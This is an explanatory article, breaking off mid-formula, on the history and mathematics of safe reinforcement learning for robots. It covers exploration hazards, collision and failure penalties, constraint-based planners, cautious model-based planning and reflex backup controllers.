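# Safe reinforcement learning: how robots that learn by trial and error came to need protection from damage

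## How reinforcement learning works and why it can break a robot

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with trial-and-error learning where errors can do damage. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent tries actions, receives a number that scores each result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the most. RL programs play Go better than any person, steer balloons through the stratosphere and make four-legged robots walk. They learn these skills by making many mistakes. A mistake in a board game only loses the game, but a mistake on a physical robot can strip a gear, smash nearby objects or injure someone, long before the robot has learned what to avoid.

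Some of the mathematics behind safe reinforcement learning goes back at least to the early 1970s, and the research draws on control engineering and finance as well as computer science. Nearly all of this research starts from the same standard description of a learning agent and changes one part of it.

### The standard problem

At each time step the agent observes a state, which for a robot is usually a list of sensor readings, and picks an action, such as a target position for each joint. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. For example, *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2 kg four-legged research robot. Its state is 24 numbers (joint angles and speeds, the motion of the body, the direction of the goal), and its action is eight joint positions. Its reward is the distance it has moved in the desired direction since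 the last step, with no penalty for damage.

By convention, the environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, including the robot's own motors and gears. Mathematically, a snapped leg is therefore a change in the environment like any other, and it counts against the agent only if it lowers the reward.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the formal version of this loop. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a table of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. This assumption doesn't always hold for real robots. If a leg has a hairline crack that no sensor detects, the same command at the same joint angles can lead to a different state than it did before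 the crack.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards each one collects over a run. The total is the return:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The choice of γ affects safety. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash ten seconds away counts a little over a third as much as a crash now (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Because both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The usual goal is therefore to find the policy with the highest average return, called the expected return.

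### Q-learning

An agent rarely knows the transition probabilities in advance. Christopher Watkins introduced a way around this in 1989, and it is still a standard teaching algorithm. In Q-learning the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action: the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After every step it corrects one entry:

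Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

- s is the state the agent was in, and a is the action it took there.
- r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the state in which the agent ended up.
- a′ stands for any action available in s′, and maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among those actions.
- γ is the discount factor.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate.
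- The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the one on the left.

The term in brackets is the difference between the value calculated from the last step and the old estimate in the table. Suppose the old estimate is 50, the reward is 10, the best estimate in the next state is 60, and γ is 0.9. The calculated value is 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64, which is 14 more than the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the table entry rises by a tenth of that difference, to 51.4.

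In a finite problem, the estimates converge to the correct values if the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Meeting the second condition in a simulated game only takes time, but a robot would have to keep repeating actions that could damage it, such as driving down the stairs.

### Exploration on a physical machine

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can get stuck, since it never finds out whether a neglected action is better. The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise picks the action that currently looks best.

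Even with ε = 0.05, meaning 5% of actions are random, a robot that decides ten times a second makes 1,800 random moves an hour, or one every two seconds. Ten decisions a second is realistic. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) describes a quadrotor drone whose trajectory planner updates about 10 times a second and whose lower-level flight controller updates around 200 times a second. At the flight controller's rate, the same ε would produce 36,000 random choices an hour.

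The same arithmetic applies to the Open Ant, a physical robot. In one set of experiments it chose among eight leg movements every half second, with ε at 0.255, so it made about 1,836 random picks an hour. One in eight of those would match the action it rated best anyway. For a second algorithm, Lupu and colleagues cut the opening phase of purely random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because random actions might damage the robot.

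Most exploration rules ignore how risky an action is, as García and Fernández observed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015). This makes random moves hazardous, because a robot is as likely to lurch to the left beside a staircase as in the middle of an empty room.

Setting ε to zero would not solve the problem either. An agent that does not yet know how its body responds cannot be sure what any action will do, including the ones it rates highest. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point and treats safety during training as still a central challenge.

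### How a robot differs from a game

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays old Atari games by pushing a real joystick, using a camera to see the screen. RL researchers have used the same games in simulation for over a decade, so the robot allows an unusually direct comparison between simulated and physical learning. In simulation, the game pauses until the agent chooses an action. The physical game keeps running, and about 165 milliseconds pass between an image appearing on the screen and the joystick reaching its new position, not counting the time a neural network needs to pick the action. With the same delay, a robot walking at one metre a second would move about 17 centimetres before its response to an image took effect.

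The hardware also wore out. The plastic gears in the first motors failed after extended use, so the team switched to metal ones. Then the joystick wore out, although people use the same model for long periods without trouble. The team traced the fault to the robot's jerky movements, smoothed them, and then added a reflex. A fast loop measures the current in each motor and, above 1,200 milliamps, makes the motor hold its position and cuts its torque for a millisecond. With these changes the robots ran for weeks. The reflex is ordinary engineering, separate from the learning algorithm, and it suggests that an RL agent often doesn't need to know about a hazard if something else handles it.

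Wear also changes the problem while the agent is solving it, so estimates that were right in the first hour may be wrong in the fifth. The Open Ant wore holes in its feet, and its walking ground fine dust off the wooden floor, which altered the grip.

A robot learning by trial and error must also be reset between attempts. A simulator can put a fallen robot back on its feet automatically, but in a laboratory a person has to do it. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, tried to avoid this with a small robot arm that practised moving a cube into a tray and taking it out again, so that each success set up the next attempt. In the first ten-minute session, the arm made 11 attempts and needed a person once. Its five failures took up 242 of the 434 seconds of movement. The arm had already learned both tasks from human demonstrations, so random exploration would probably lose more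 time to failures and need more human help. This method can return the cube to its starting position, but it can't repair damage such as a stripped gear.

### Kinds of damage and kinds of safety

Exploration can harm the robot, its surroundings or people (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*). These three kinds of harm need different treatment. Damage to the robot mostly means spending money and time on repairs. The parts for an Open Ant cost about $2,200, and when a leg broke during training, the team had the robot running again within ten minutes. A laboratory can reasonably accept some damage of this kind while a robot learns.

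Damage to surroundings is harder to prevent because the robot's sensors may not detect it. Someone has to specify in advance that, say, the gripper must not apply more than 5 newtons to a cable or press on a painted surface. A current limit like the one on the Atari robot protects the motors but would not stop a stronger arm from knocking a glass off a table.

Designers have much less freedom to trade harm against performance when the harm is to people. Industrial standards, chiefly ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, help determine which forces and speeds are acceptable when a robot works alongside humans. The robot has to stay within these limits despite noisy sensors and an imperfect model of its own motion. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) treats these two sources of uncertainty as central to the problem.

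Brunke and colleagues call for safety both in the finished policy and during learning, partly to avoid expensive hardware failures. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. In a well-known classroom exercise, an agent on a grid must walk from one end of a cliff edge to the other. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off, which also sends it back to the start. With ε at 0.1, a Q-learning agent finds the shortest path, along the edge, but keeps falling off because of its random moves. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, updates its estimates with the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random, instead of the best available action. It settles on a longer path away from the edge and earns more points during training. Once the random moves stop, the Q-learning agent never falls and has the better route, even though it had more accidents while learning.

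The most widely used definition of safe RL, from García and Fernández, is learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both. The definition is deliberately loose, so a method qualifies even if it protects only the finished policy or only the training period. Many of the papers in their survey use "risk" to mean the chance that a policy with an excellent average return does very badly on a particular run, which need not involve physical danger. A trading program could therefore need safe RL as much as a helicopter does. For a robot, this risk and physical danger tend to coincide, because a very bad run usually involves a crash.

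### Two routes

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A robot has to reach the far side of a ravine. It can take a ledge, which gets it across 95% of the time for a return of 100, and the other 5% of the time it falls and is a wreck, for a return of 0. Or it can go the long way round, which always works but takes longer, for a return of 80. The expected returns are:

- Ledge: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95
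- Long way: 1.00 × 80 = 80

An agent that maximises expected return takes the ledge, because its expected return is 95 and the alternative's is 80. It would prefer the ledge as long as the chance of a fall stayed below 20%. A fall counts only as a missed reward of 100, so destroying the robot scores the same as leaving it in the shed.

Q-learning would arrive at the same choice through experience, but it would wreck robots along the way. If the estimate for the ledge has settled at 95 and α is 0.1, a fall brings it down to 85.5. That is still above 80, so the replacement robot takes the ledge too. A second fall in a row brings the estimate to about 77, and the agent switches to the long way. But exploration still sends a robot along the ledge now and then, and two safe crossings lift the estimate back above 80. Measuring the 5% chance of a fall directly, to within about one percentage point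 (one standard error), would take around 475 crossings and wreck about 24 robots.

All of this assumes that every run starts with a working robot, as it would in a game. If a robot that falls is not replaced, it collects no further reward. Over N planned trips, a robot that always takes the ledge then collects 1,900 × (1 − 0.95ᴺ) on average, while one that always goes the long way collects 80 × N. The ledge has the higher average total for up to seven trips. At eight, the long way is slightly ahead, 640 to 639.5, and at twenty the totals are 1,600 for the long way and about 1,219 for the ledge.

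## 1983 to 1994: damage as a punishment signal

The robot at the ravine takes the ledge because falling carries no penalty beyond the missed reward. The obvious remedy is to subtract points for falling, and some of the first reinforcement learners already worked this way in the 1980s. Their designers mostly treated failures as information for the learner and worried less about the harm, since many of these machines existed only in simulation.

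### The pole on the cart

In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) described a program that learned to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right at every step. Its only feedback was a signal that was −1 when the pole fell too far or the cart hit an end of the track, and 0 at all other times. Either failure also ended the trial.

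If every trial ends in failure, the signals in each trial add up to −1, so only the discount factor makes a late failure better than an early one. With γ = 0.95 and 50 steps a second, a failure 0.2 seconds away counts as −0.60, and a failure two seconds away as −0.006. The learner therefore gains by delaying failure, and if it can delay failure long enough, it has learned to balance the pole.

The push that dooms the pole may come well before the pole drops, which makes it hard to know which push to blame. The program dealt with this by having two parts, as Barto, Sutton and Watkins explain in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* (1989). One part chose the pushes. The other, the adaptive critic, learned to predict how much punishment lay ahead, and changes in its prediction served as feedback at every step. In slightly simplified form, that feedback is:

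r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the critic's prediction for state s, and the other symbols mean the same as in Q-learning. If the critic rates an upright pole at −0.1 and a steeply leaning one at −0.6, a push that takes the pole from upright to leaning produces 0 + 0.95 × (−0.6) + 0.1 = −0.47, even though the pole hasn't fallen. But the critic can make such predictions only after the pole has fallen in earlier attempts.

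In *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), Selfridge, Sutton and Barto counted how many times a simulated pole fell before a program learned to balance it. A typical run needed about 70 trials before the program could keep the pole up for 10,000 steps, or 3.3 minutes. Learning from scratch on a two-metre track took more than 250 failures, while a learner that started on a 4.8-metre track and moved to shorter ones in stages needed 82 in total. On a physical cart, starting on the longer track would have avoided well over 150 dropped poles and collisions without any change to the algorithm.

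The team also added a second penalty, a tenth the size of the penalty for failure, for holding the pole within one degree of vertical. Although vertical is the natural position for a balanced pole, the program cut its time there from 22% to 8% without being told how. When the team raised the new penalty, that time fell further, but the program also failed more often because the penalty for hitting the stops was now smaller by comparison. Robot designers face the same problem, since a heavier penalty for one kind of damage can lead to more of another.

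### Genghis

In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, Maes and Brooks (1990) had Genghis, a small six-legged robot at MIT, learn to walk from two kinds of feedback. Touch sensors on its belly gave negative feedback when the body hit the floor, and a trailing wheel gave positive feedback when the robot moved forward.

Genghis had no central planner. Its control program consisted of separate behaviours, such as swinging one particular leg forward. Each behaviour had a list of preconditions, facts about the robot's current state that had to be true before the behaviour could become active. The robot could move each leg from the start, but it had to learn when to do so.

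Each behaviour learned separately by counting how often each kind of feedback arrived while it was active and while it was not. It used these counts to calculate correlations, which range from −1 to 1. Suppose a leg swung forward in 20 of the last 40 time steps, and the belly touched the floor in 10 of those 20 steps but only 2 of the others. The correlation between swinging that leg and the belly touching the floor is then about 0.44. If a behaviour's activity did not correlate with positive feedback, the behaviour was irrelevant to walking, and the robot would use it less.

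A relevant behaviour could still be unreliable, meaning that the same movement led to a fall only some of the time. The behaviour then monitored one more condition, such as whether the neighbouring leg was in the air. If nine out of ten falls happened with that leg raised, the behaviour added a precondition that the leg must be down. It kept adding conditions until its results were consistent enough.

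The two kinds of feedback could conflict. Swinging a leg while its neighbour was up might make the robot both move forward and fall on its belly more often. The negative feedback then took priority, and the behaviour adopted the condition that avoided falls. If the program had added rewards and penalties together, enough forward movement could have outweighed a fall.

Genghis learned to walk in about 10 minutes when each behaviour went through the possible conditions in a fixed order, and in about 1 minute 45 seconds with a better search order. It learned the tripod gait, in which three legs always support the body while the other three swing forward. These times are very short for a physical machine, in large part because the designers had supplied the leg movements and a short list of conditions that might matter, which left the robot little to discover. The robot also stood close to the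 floor, so it could fall repeatedly with little harm.

The method did not work well on a robot that was harder to balance. *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot* (Taylor, 1993) applied it to a simulated four-legged robot, which never completely learned to avoid falling. Some modified versions fell only occasionally, but adding noise to the leg movements to make the simulation more realistic sometimes made the results drastically worse. A six-legged robot can lift three legs and still stand on the other three, whereas a four-legged robot has only three left as soon as it lifts one, and it must also keep its weight above the triangle formed by those feet. Negative feedback can steer a learner towards stable combinations of movements only if the available movements allow them.

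### Learning from collisions

Other researchers applied the same idea to robots that drive. *Learning to Avoid Obstacles Through Reinforcement* (Millán and Torras, 1991) presented a neural network that learned paths around obstacles for a mobile robot. In *Obstacle Avoidance through Reinforcement Learning* (1991), Prescott and Mayhew trained a simulated vehicle that measured the distance to obstacles only straight ahead and 60 degrees to either side. After each collision, the vehicle received negative feedback, backed up a little and set off at a random angle. If it was stuck, the simulator moved it somewhere else.

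Prescott and Mayhew realised that penalising collisions alone would make standing still or driving in a small safe circle the best policy, so they added a reward for keeping up a good speed. After 50,000 training steps, the vehicle had learned to swerve around distant obstacles and to brake and reverse when it was too close to turn. The average distance between collisions had risen from about 0.9 metres to 47.4 metres, but a real robot with this record, driving at half a metre a second, would still hit something about every minute and a half.

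### Rules against harm in planning agents

A collision penalty covers only the harm that a sensor detects. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) looked at harm to an agent's surroundings more generally. One of its examples is a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

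Their agents did not learn by trial and error. They were planners: programs that receive a description of the world and of what each action does, and search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. Weld and Etzioni gave the planner two kinds of constraint in addition to its goal:

- **dont-disturb(C)** forbids the agent to make condition C false at any point in the plan. If C is already false at the start, the agent does not have to fix it.
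- **restore(C)** lets the agent make C false along the way, but if C was true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless this conflicts with the goal.

Dont-disturb constraints take priority over the goal, so the agent must refuse an order it can carry out only by breaking one. The goal takes priority over restore constraints. For example, a kitchen robot might have a dont-disturb constraint against injuring the cat and a restore constraint on closed drawers. It must refuse any task that it can complete only by injuring the cat. It may open a drawer to fetch a spoon and should then close it, but it leaves the drawer open if it can't complete its task otherwise.

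Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint. The paper's main example is a software agent that has to free disk space without deleting any file that lacks a backup on tape. When an action threatens a constraint, the planner has four options:

- **Disavow:** if the harmful effect was already true at the start, the action does no new harm and can stay.
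- **Confront:** if the effect occurs only under certain circumstances, plan to prevent those circumstances.
- **Evade:** if the constraint allows an alternative, make the alternative true. Here, the agent copies the file to tape and then deletes it.
- **Refuse:** drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a numerical score for every state of the world, much as a reward function does. They chose constraints instead because a planner looking for the highest score may have to examine every possible plan, whereas a planner with constraints can stop at the first acceptable one. With constraints, the designer also doesn't have to assign a point value to each thing the agent might harm, such as a cat.

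This approach assumes that the planner has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a fully predictable result. The last assumption doesn't hold for a robot at a ravine. The framework can't express "falls 5% of the time", so it must treat crossing the ledge as either always succeeding, which leaves the planner free to take the ledge, or always ending in a fall, which makes it go the long way round however small the real chance of a fall is. Weld and Etzioni asked how to weaken these assumptions, and how to handle trade-offs without heavy computation.

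### How large should the penalty be?

A penalty can express a 5% chance, but someone has to choose its size. Suppose a fall at the ravine costs P points. The expected return from the ledge is then:

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × P = 95 − 0.05P

The long way is still worth 80. The two routes are worth the same when 95 − 0.05P = 80, so the break-even penalty P is 300. The robot takes the ledge if the penalty is lower than that and goes the long way if it is higher.

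A designer who wants the robot to go the long way therefore needs to know roughly how likely a fall is. If the chance of a fall is p and the other numbers stay the same, the penalty has to exceed 20/p − 100:

| Chance of a fall | Penalty needed to make the robot go the long way |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 100 |
| 5% | more than 300 |
| 1% | more than 1,900 |
| 0.1% | more than 19,900 |

The robot usually has yet to learn these probabilities. The threshold also depends on the other rewards. If the long way were worth only 60, the penalty would have to exceed 700.

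In principle, the designer could set the penalty to the real cost of the damage. If a wrecked robot costs as much as 250 points' worth of deliveries, an agent with a penalty of 250 is right to take the ledge. This works reasonably well for damage to gears and legs, but is much harder to defend when a pedestrian gets hurt.

Later work on self-driving cars shows how far off a hand-picked number can be. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined nine published reward functions. Seven of them gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. The team also calculated, much as in the ravine example, how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving still scored higher than staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times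 as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

Researchers choose very different penalties for a collision. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses −5 for a collision and +10 for reaching the destination. Leaving aside its rewards for progress and speed, a car that crashed on 60% of its trips would still average +1 per trip, more than the 0 it would get for staying parked. In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), the penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. A collision at the top speed of 6 metres per second loses the car 36,500 points, as much as standing still for 9,125 time steps. A penalty that grows with speed at least reflects how severe the crash is. *A Review of Reward Functions for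 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends this over a fixed, hand-picked number, which is hard to interpret and depends heavily on the size of the other rewards.

Most designers seem to find the size of the penalty by trial and error. Knox and colleagues heard from the teams behind eight papers, and all eight had adjusted their rewards until the trained policy looked satisfactory. In simulation this mainly takes computing time. On a physical robot, each new value would mean another round of training and more crashes.

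### The case for penalties

Penalties are popular because the designer only has to change one number in the reward function, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can then run as before. The pole-balancing experiment with the forbidden region showed that the designer also doesn't have to work out how to avoid the damage.

A mathematical argument also supports penalties for failure. In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues studied systems in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. They assumed that once a system leaves the states from which it can avoid failure forever, it fails within a fixed maximum time. Under these conditions, there is always a finite penalty large enough that the best policy for the penalised problem never fails if failure is avoidable, and earns as much reward as any policy that never fails. Any larger penalty works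 equally well, so a designer could simply pick a huge one.

The smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to calculate, but the proof shows that it must be larger when the crash can come long after the fatal mistake, because discounting shrinks delayed penalties. If a robot can be doomed for 100 steps before it crashes, a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the penalty by a factor of more than 37,000. A discount factor of 0.99 shrinks it by a factor of less than three, which is easy to make up for. Massiani and colleagues also warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble. The driving system with the 36,500-point collision penalty had a similar problem. Its predicted values jumped so sharply near a collision that the team had to train it to predict collision penalties separately from the other rewards.

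A huge penalty is harmless only if the robot has a risk-free option. Suppose the long way round also wrecks the robot once in 1,000 trips. With a penalty above 79,920, the expected return of both routes is negative, and the best policy is to stay in the shed. Knox and colleagues point out that a learner can get stuck like this even when a good policy exists. Early in training it drives badly, so it correctly learns that driving is a bad idea for now, and then never gets the practice it needs. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the robot improves.

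Penalties also work badly when the designer is willing to accept some risk. Suppose the owner of the ravine robot can tolerate a fall on 1% of trips. The best plan is to take the ledge on one trip in five, at random, since a fifth of 5% is 1%. This averages 83 points a trip before any penalty, compared with 80 for always going the long way. But no penalty reliably produces this plan. The robot always takes the ledge if the penalty is below 300 and never takes it if the penalty is above 300. At exactly 300, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so the robot could just as well take the ledge every time. Massiani and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with another small example. Later researchers dealt with it by setting a budget for damage and adjusting the penalty automatically to meet that budget.

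### Learning from damage means having some

Even a well-chosen penalty has no effect on a new robot until it does some damage. Suppose the penalty for a fall is 400, so the ledge is worth 75 on average, less than the long way. A Q-learning robot that has crossed the ledge safely many times will estimate its value at close to 100, because the robot has never received the penalty. It keeps using the ledge until it falls, which takes 20 crossings on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, the fall then lowers the estimate to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−400) = 50, and the replacement robot goes the long way.

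Raising the penalty to 4,000 would lower the estimate to −310, but the first robot would be just as wrecked. The larger penalty only makes the effect last longer. It takes 29 safe exploratory crossings in a row to make the ledge look better than the long way again, compared with nine for a penalty of 400.

Designers can reduce the damage by penalising situations that usually come before it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* describes penalties for cars based on the time to collision, which is how soon the car would hit something if nothing changed. The learner is then penalised for a near miss, so it can learn from mistakes that do no harm. But the designer has to know beforehand which situations lead to damage, and a rough guess can discourage safe behaviour. For example, Knox and colleagues note that a penalty for changing lanes would also discourage a car from moving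 away from someone who is driving erratically.

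## 1993 to 2002: keeping exploration inside safe behaviour

A penalty teaches a robot to avoid damage only after some damage has happened. In the 1990s several researchers tried to prevent the damage by limiting how the learner could explore. Some designed the set of actions so that even a random choice would do no harm. Others kept the learner close to situations it already had data about, or let a simple hand-written controller take over when the learner met something new.

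All of these methods need someone to know something about the task beforehand. At the ravine, for example, the designer could delete the ledge from the robot's list of actions. The robot would then never fall, even if it explored at random, and it would collect 80 points on every trip instead of an average of 95. But the designer has to know that the ledge is dangerous. If the ledge is perfectly safe, the robot loses 20 points a trip and can never find out.

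### Mixing two safe controllers

Reinforcement learning researchers usually gave their agents the most basic actions a machine had, such as a push in one direction for one time step. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning* (1993), Singh, Barto and colleagues called this restriction arbitrary. An action can also be a controller that keeps steering the robot in response to its position. If every available controller avoids obstacles, the agent can experiment with them much more freely.

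Their simulated robot had to reach a goal as quickly as possible without touching the walls. The team built two controllers for it, both from Laplace's equation:

∂²φ/∂x² + ∂²φ/∂y² = 0

Here x and y are the robot's coordinates, and φ (phi) assigns a height to every point on the floor. The heights form a landscape with the goal at its lowest point, and the robot moves downhill. To find the heights, a computer divides the floor into small squares and repeatedly sets each free square to the average of its neighbours until the numbers stop changing. In a corridor of five squares, with a wall fixed at 1 at one end and the goal fixed at 0 at the other, the three squares in between settle at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Because an average can't be lower than all the numbers in it, the landscape has no hollows where the robot could get stuck before reaching the goal.

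The two controllers differ in how they treat the walls:

- **The Dirichlet controller** gives all walls the same large height. Downhill from a wall is then straight away from it, so the robot tends to keep its distance.
- **The Neumann controller** requires the ground next to a wall to be level in the direction of the wall. Downhill then runs parallel to the wall, so the robot tends to skirt it.

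The agent combines them:

action = [1 − k(s)] π_D(s) + k(s) π_N(s)

- s is the state, which consists of the robot's position and velocity.
- π_D(s) and π_N(s) are the movements that the Dirichlet and Neumann controllers recommend in that state.
- k(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the Neumann controller's share.

The agent learns only k(s), using Q-learning. At a wall, one controller's output points straight away from it and the other's points along it. No mixture of the two leads into the wall, so even random values of k would not cause a collision. Any mixture with k below 1 leads away from the wall. If k is 0.8 and both outputs are equally strong, the robot leaves at an angle of about 14 degrees.

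The two recommendations could in principle be exact opposites somewhere and cancel out, stranding the robot. Singh and colleagues considered this extremely unlikely and noted that the program could check for it.

More seriously, the guarantee assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly. The landscapes depend only on position, but the simulated robot had mass and a maximum acceleration. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, whichever way the controllers direct it. For such a robot, Singh and colleagues claimed only a lower risk of collisions.

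They tested the method in a pair of rooms joined by a corridor and in a horseshoe-shaped corridor. In both, the learned mixture reached the goal faster than either controller alone. In the two-room environment, the agent learned to follow the Neumann controller in the left room and the Dirichlet controller in the right room.

The team also trained an ordinary Q-learning agent, which chose the robot's accelerations directly, in the two rooms. It needed more than 20,000 trials to match what the mixing agent had achieved in 100, and it crashed into the walls more than 200 times, but its final solution was 6% better. The mixing agent learned quickly because it chose only one number and its controllers already led to the goal. But it could move only in directions between the two recommendations, which ruled out some fast manoeuvres, such as heading straight for a wall and turning at the last moment.

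### Caution where data are scarce

Laplace's equation is useful only if the designer knows where the walls are. Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996) dealt with systems that nobody can fully describe in advance. A typical case is a factory production line that has always run at cautious settings. Its managers want it to respond faster, but they have data from only a narrow range of settings and can't lose much production while a program learns.

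Schneider's program starts with data from an existing controller and then repeats four steps:

1. Build a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Use the model to plan a policy.
3. Run the system with that policy and record what happens.
4. Add the new data and start again, until performance stops improving.

The model predicts from stored cases, giving more weight to those more similar to the current situation. A case at distance d from that situation has weight exp(−d²/K), where K sets how quickly the weight drops with distance. With K = 1, a case at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. The prediction is a probability distribution, which is narrow where the model has many similar cases and wide where it has few. Schneider considered this indication of uncertainty at least as important as accurate predictions where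 data are plentiful.

The planner then calculates V(x), the lowest expected cost of finishing the task from state x, by applying this rule over and over:

V(x) ← minᵤ { L(x, u) + E[V(x′)] }

- u is an action, and minᵤ means that the planner picks the action with the lowest total.
- L(x, u) is the immediate cost of taking action u in state x.
- x′ is the next state, and E[V(x′)] is the average future cost over all the next states that the model's distribution allows.

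Schneider's planner considers the range of next states its model predicts, whereas a planner that treated its model as exact would use only the single predicted next state. In Schneider's test problem, a disaster carries a penalty of 1,000,000 points, so a 1% chance of disaster adds 10,000 points to the expected penalty. The planner therefore favours actions whose results the model can predict well.

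The test problem was a simulated pole on a cart, with the equations Barto, Sutton and Anderson had used in 1983. This time the program had to move the cart 17 units to a target as quickly as possible without dropping the pole. Schneider compared the cautious planner with a standard linear controller and with a planner that treated its model as accurate.

| Method | Data points used | Cost of the task |
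|---|---|---|
| Linear controller | 20 | failure |
| Planner that trusts its model | 50 | failure |
| Cautious planner, first run | 50 | 12,393 |
| Cautious planner, second run | 221 | 7,114 |
| Cautious planner, third run | 272 | 6,270 |

The linear controller could manage a distance of 10 units, and the planner that treated its model as accurate could manage 12. That planner had as many data points as the cautious planner had on its first run, so the difference in their results came from how they handled uncertainty. The less cautious planner failed because its best plan took the pole to angles and speeds far outside the data.

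On its first run, the cautious planner kept the pole within about 7 degrees of vertical and let the cart go well past the target instead of braking hard. Each run supplied data from slightly bolder movements, which made the next plan bolder still. By the third run, the penalty that the planner minimised had halved, and the pole had never fallen.

These results come from one simulated task, and the method offers no guarantee. The planner also assumes that the model's errors at successive steps are independent, although Schneider acknowledged that they are highly correlated. If the model underestimates how fast the pole is tipping, it will probably do so again a moment later. The planner can therefore underestimate how far a plan will go wrong. Over ten steps, independent errors of one unit each typically add up to about 3 units because some cancel out, while identical errors add up to 10.

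Schneider borrowed the idea of caution from dual control, a branch of control theory in which a controller learns about a system while running it. Dual control also includes probing, which means accepting some risk now to collect data that will improve performance later. Schneider deliberately left probing out, so the planner learned about new situations only when it entered them for other reasons.

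At the ravine, this could keep the robot off the ledge forever. Suppose it has no data about the ledge and starts by treating every possible chance of a fall, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. The average is 50%, which makes the ledge worth 50 points, so the robot goes the long way. Those trips provide no information about the ledge, so its estimate stays at 50%.

Now suppose an operator steers the robot safely across the ledge four times. The estimated chance of a fall drops to one in six, so the ledge is now worth 83 points and the robot starts to use it. With more experience the estimate settles near the true 5%, and the robot keeps using the ledge and occasionally falls off. This kind of caution protects a robot from risks it knows little about, but the designer still needs a large enough penalty to make it avoid a risk it has measured.

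### Starting from reflexes

Kaiser, Klingspor and colleagues wrote in *Achieving Intelligence in Mobility* (1994) that random exploration was not feasible on a real robot because it was unsafe. One of their robots, TESEO, was a wheeled cylinder about 46 cm across and 76 cm tall, with touch, infrared and ultrasonic sensors. It began with reflexes, simple hand-written rules such as "if the goal is to the left, move left".

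Millán (1996), in *Rapid, safe, and incremental learning of navigation strategies*, presented the method in more detail. The robot's memory is empty at first and fills up as follows:

1. The robot compares its current sensor readings with the situations in its memory.
2. If none is similar enough, or if the last action led to a failure, a reflex chooses the next action.
3. The robot stores the new situation, with the reflex's choice as the preferred action.
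4. Whenever a similar situation comes up again, the robot uses its stored preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts them.

The reflexes serve as a backup policy, a trusted controller that takes over when the learner can't be relied on. They also give the learner a reasonable starting point in every new situation.

Millán, Posenato and Dedieu (2002), in *Continuous-Action Q-Learning*, showed how such a robot can explore without making wild moves. Their robot had five basic steering commands, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right in steps of 15. When it stored a new situation, the reflex's command received a value of 3 and the others received random values between 0 and 1.5. The robot then steered mostly according to the command with the highest value, but leaned towards the commands on either side. The weight of each neighbouring command was:

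1 / (2 + D²)

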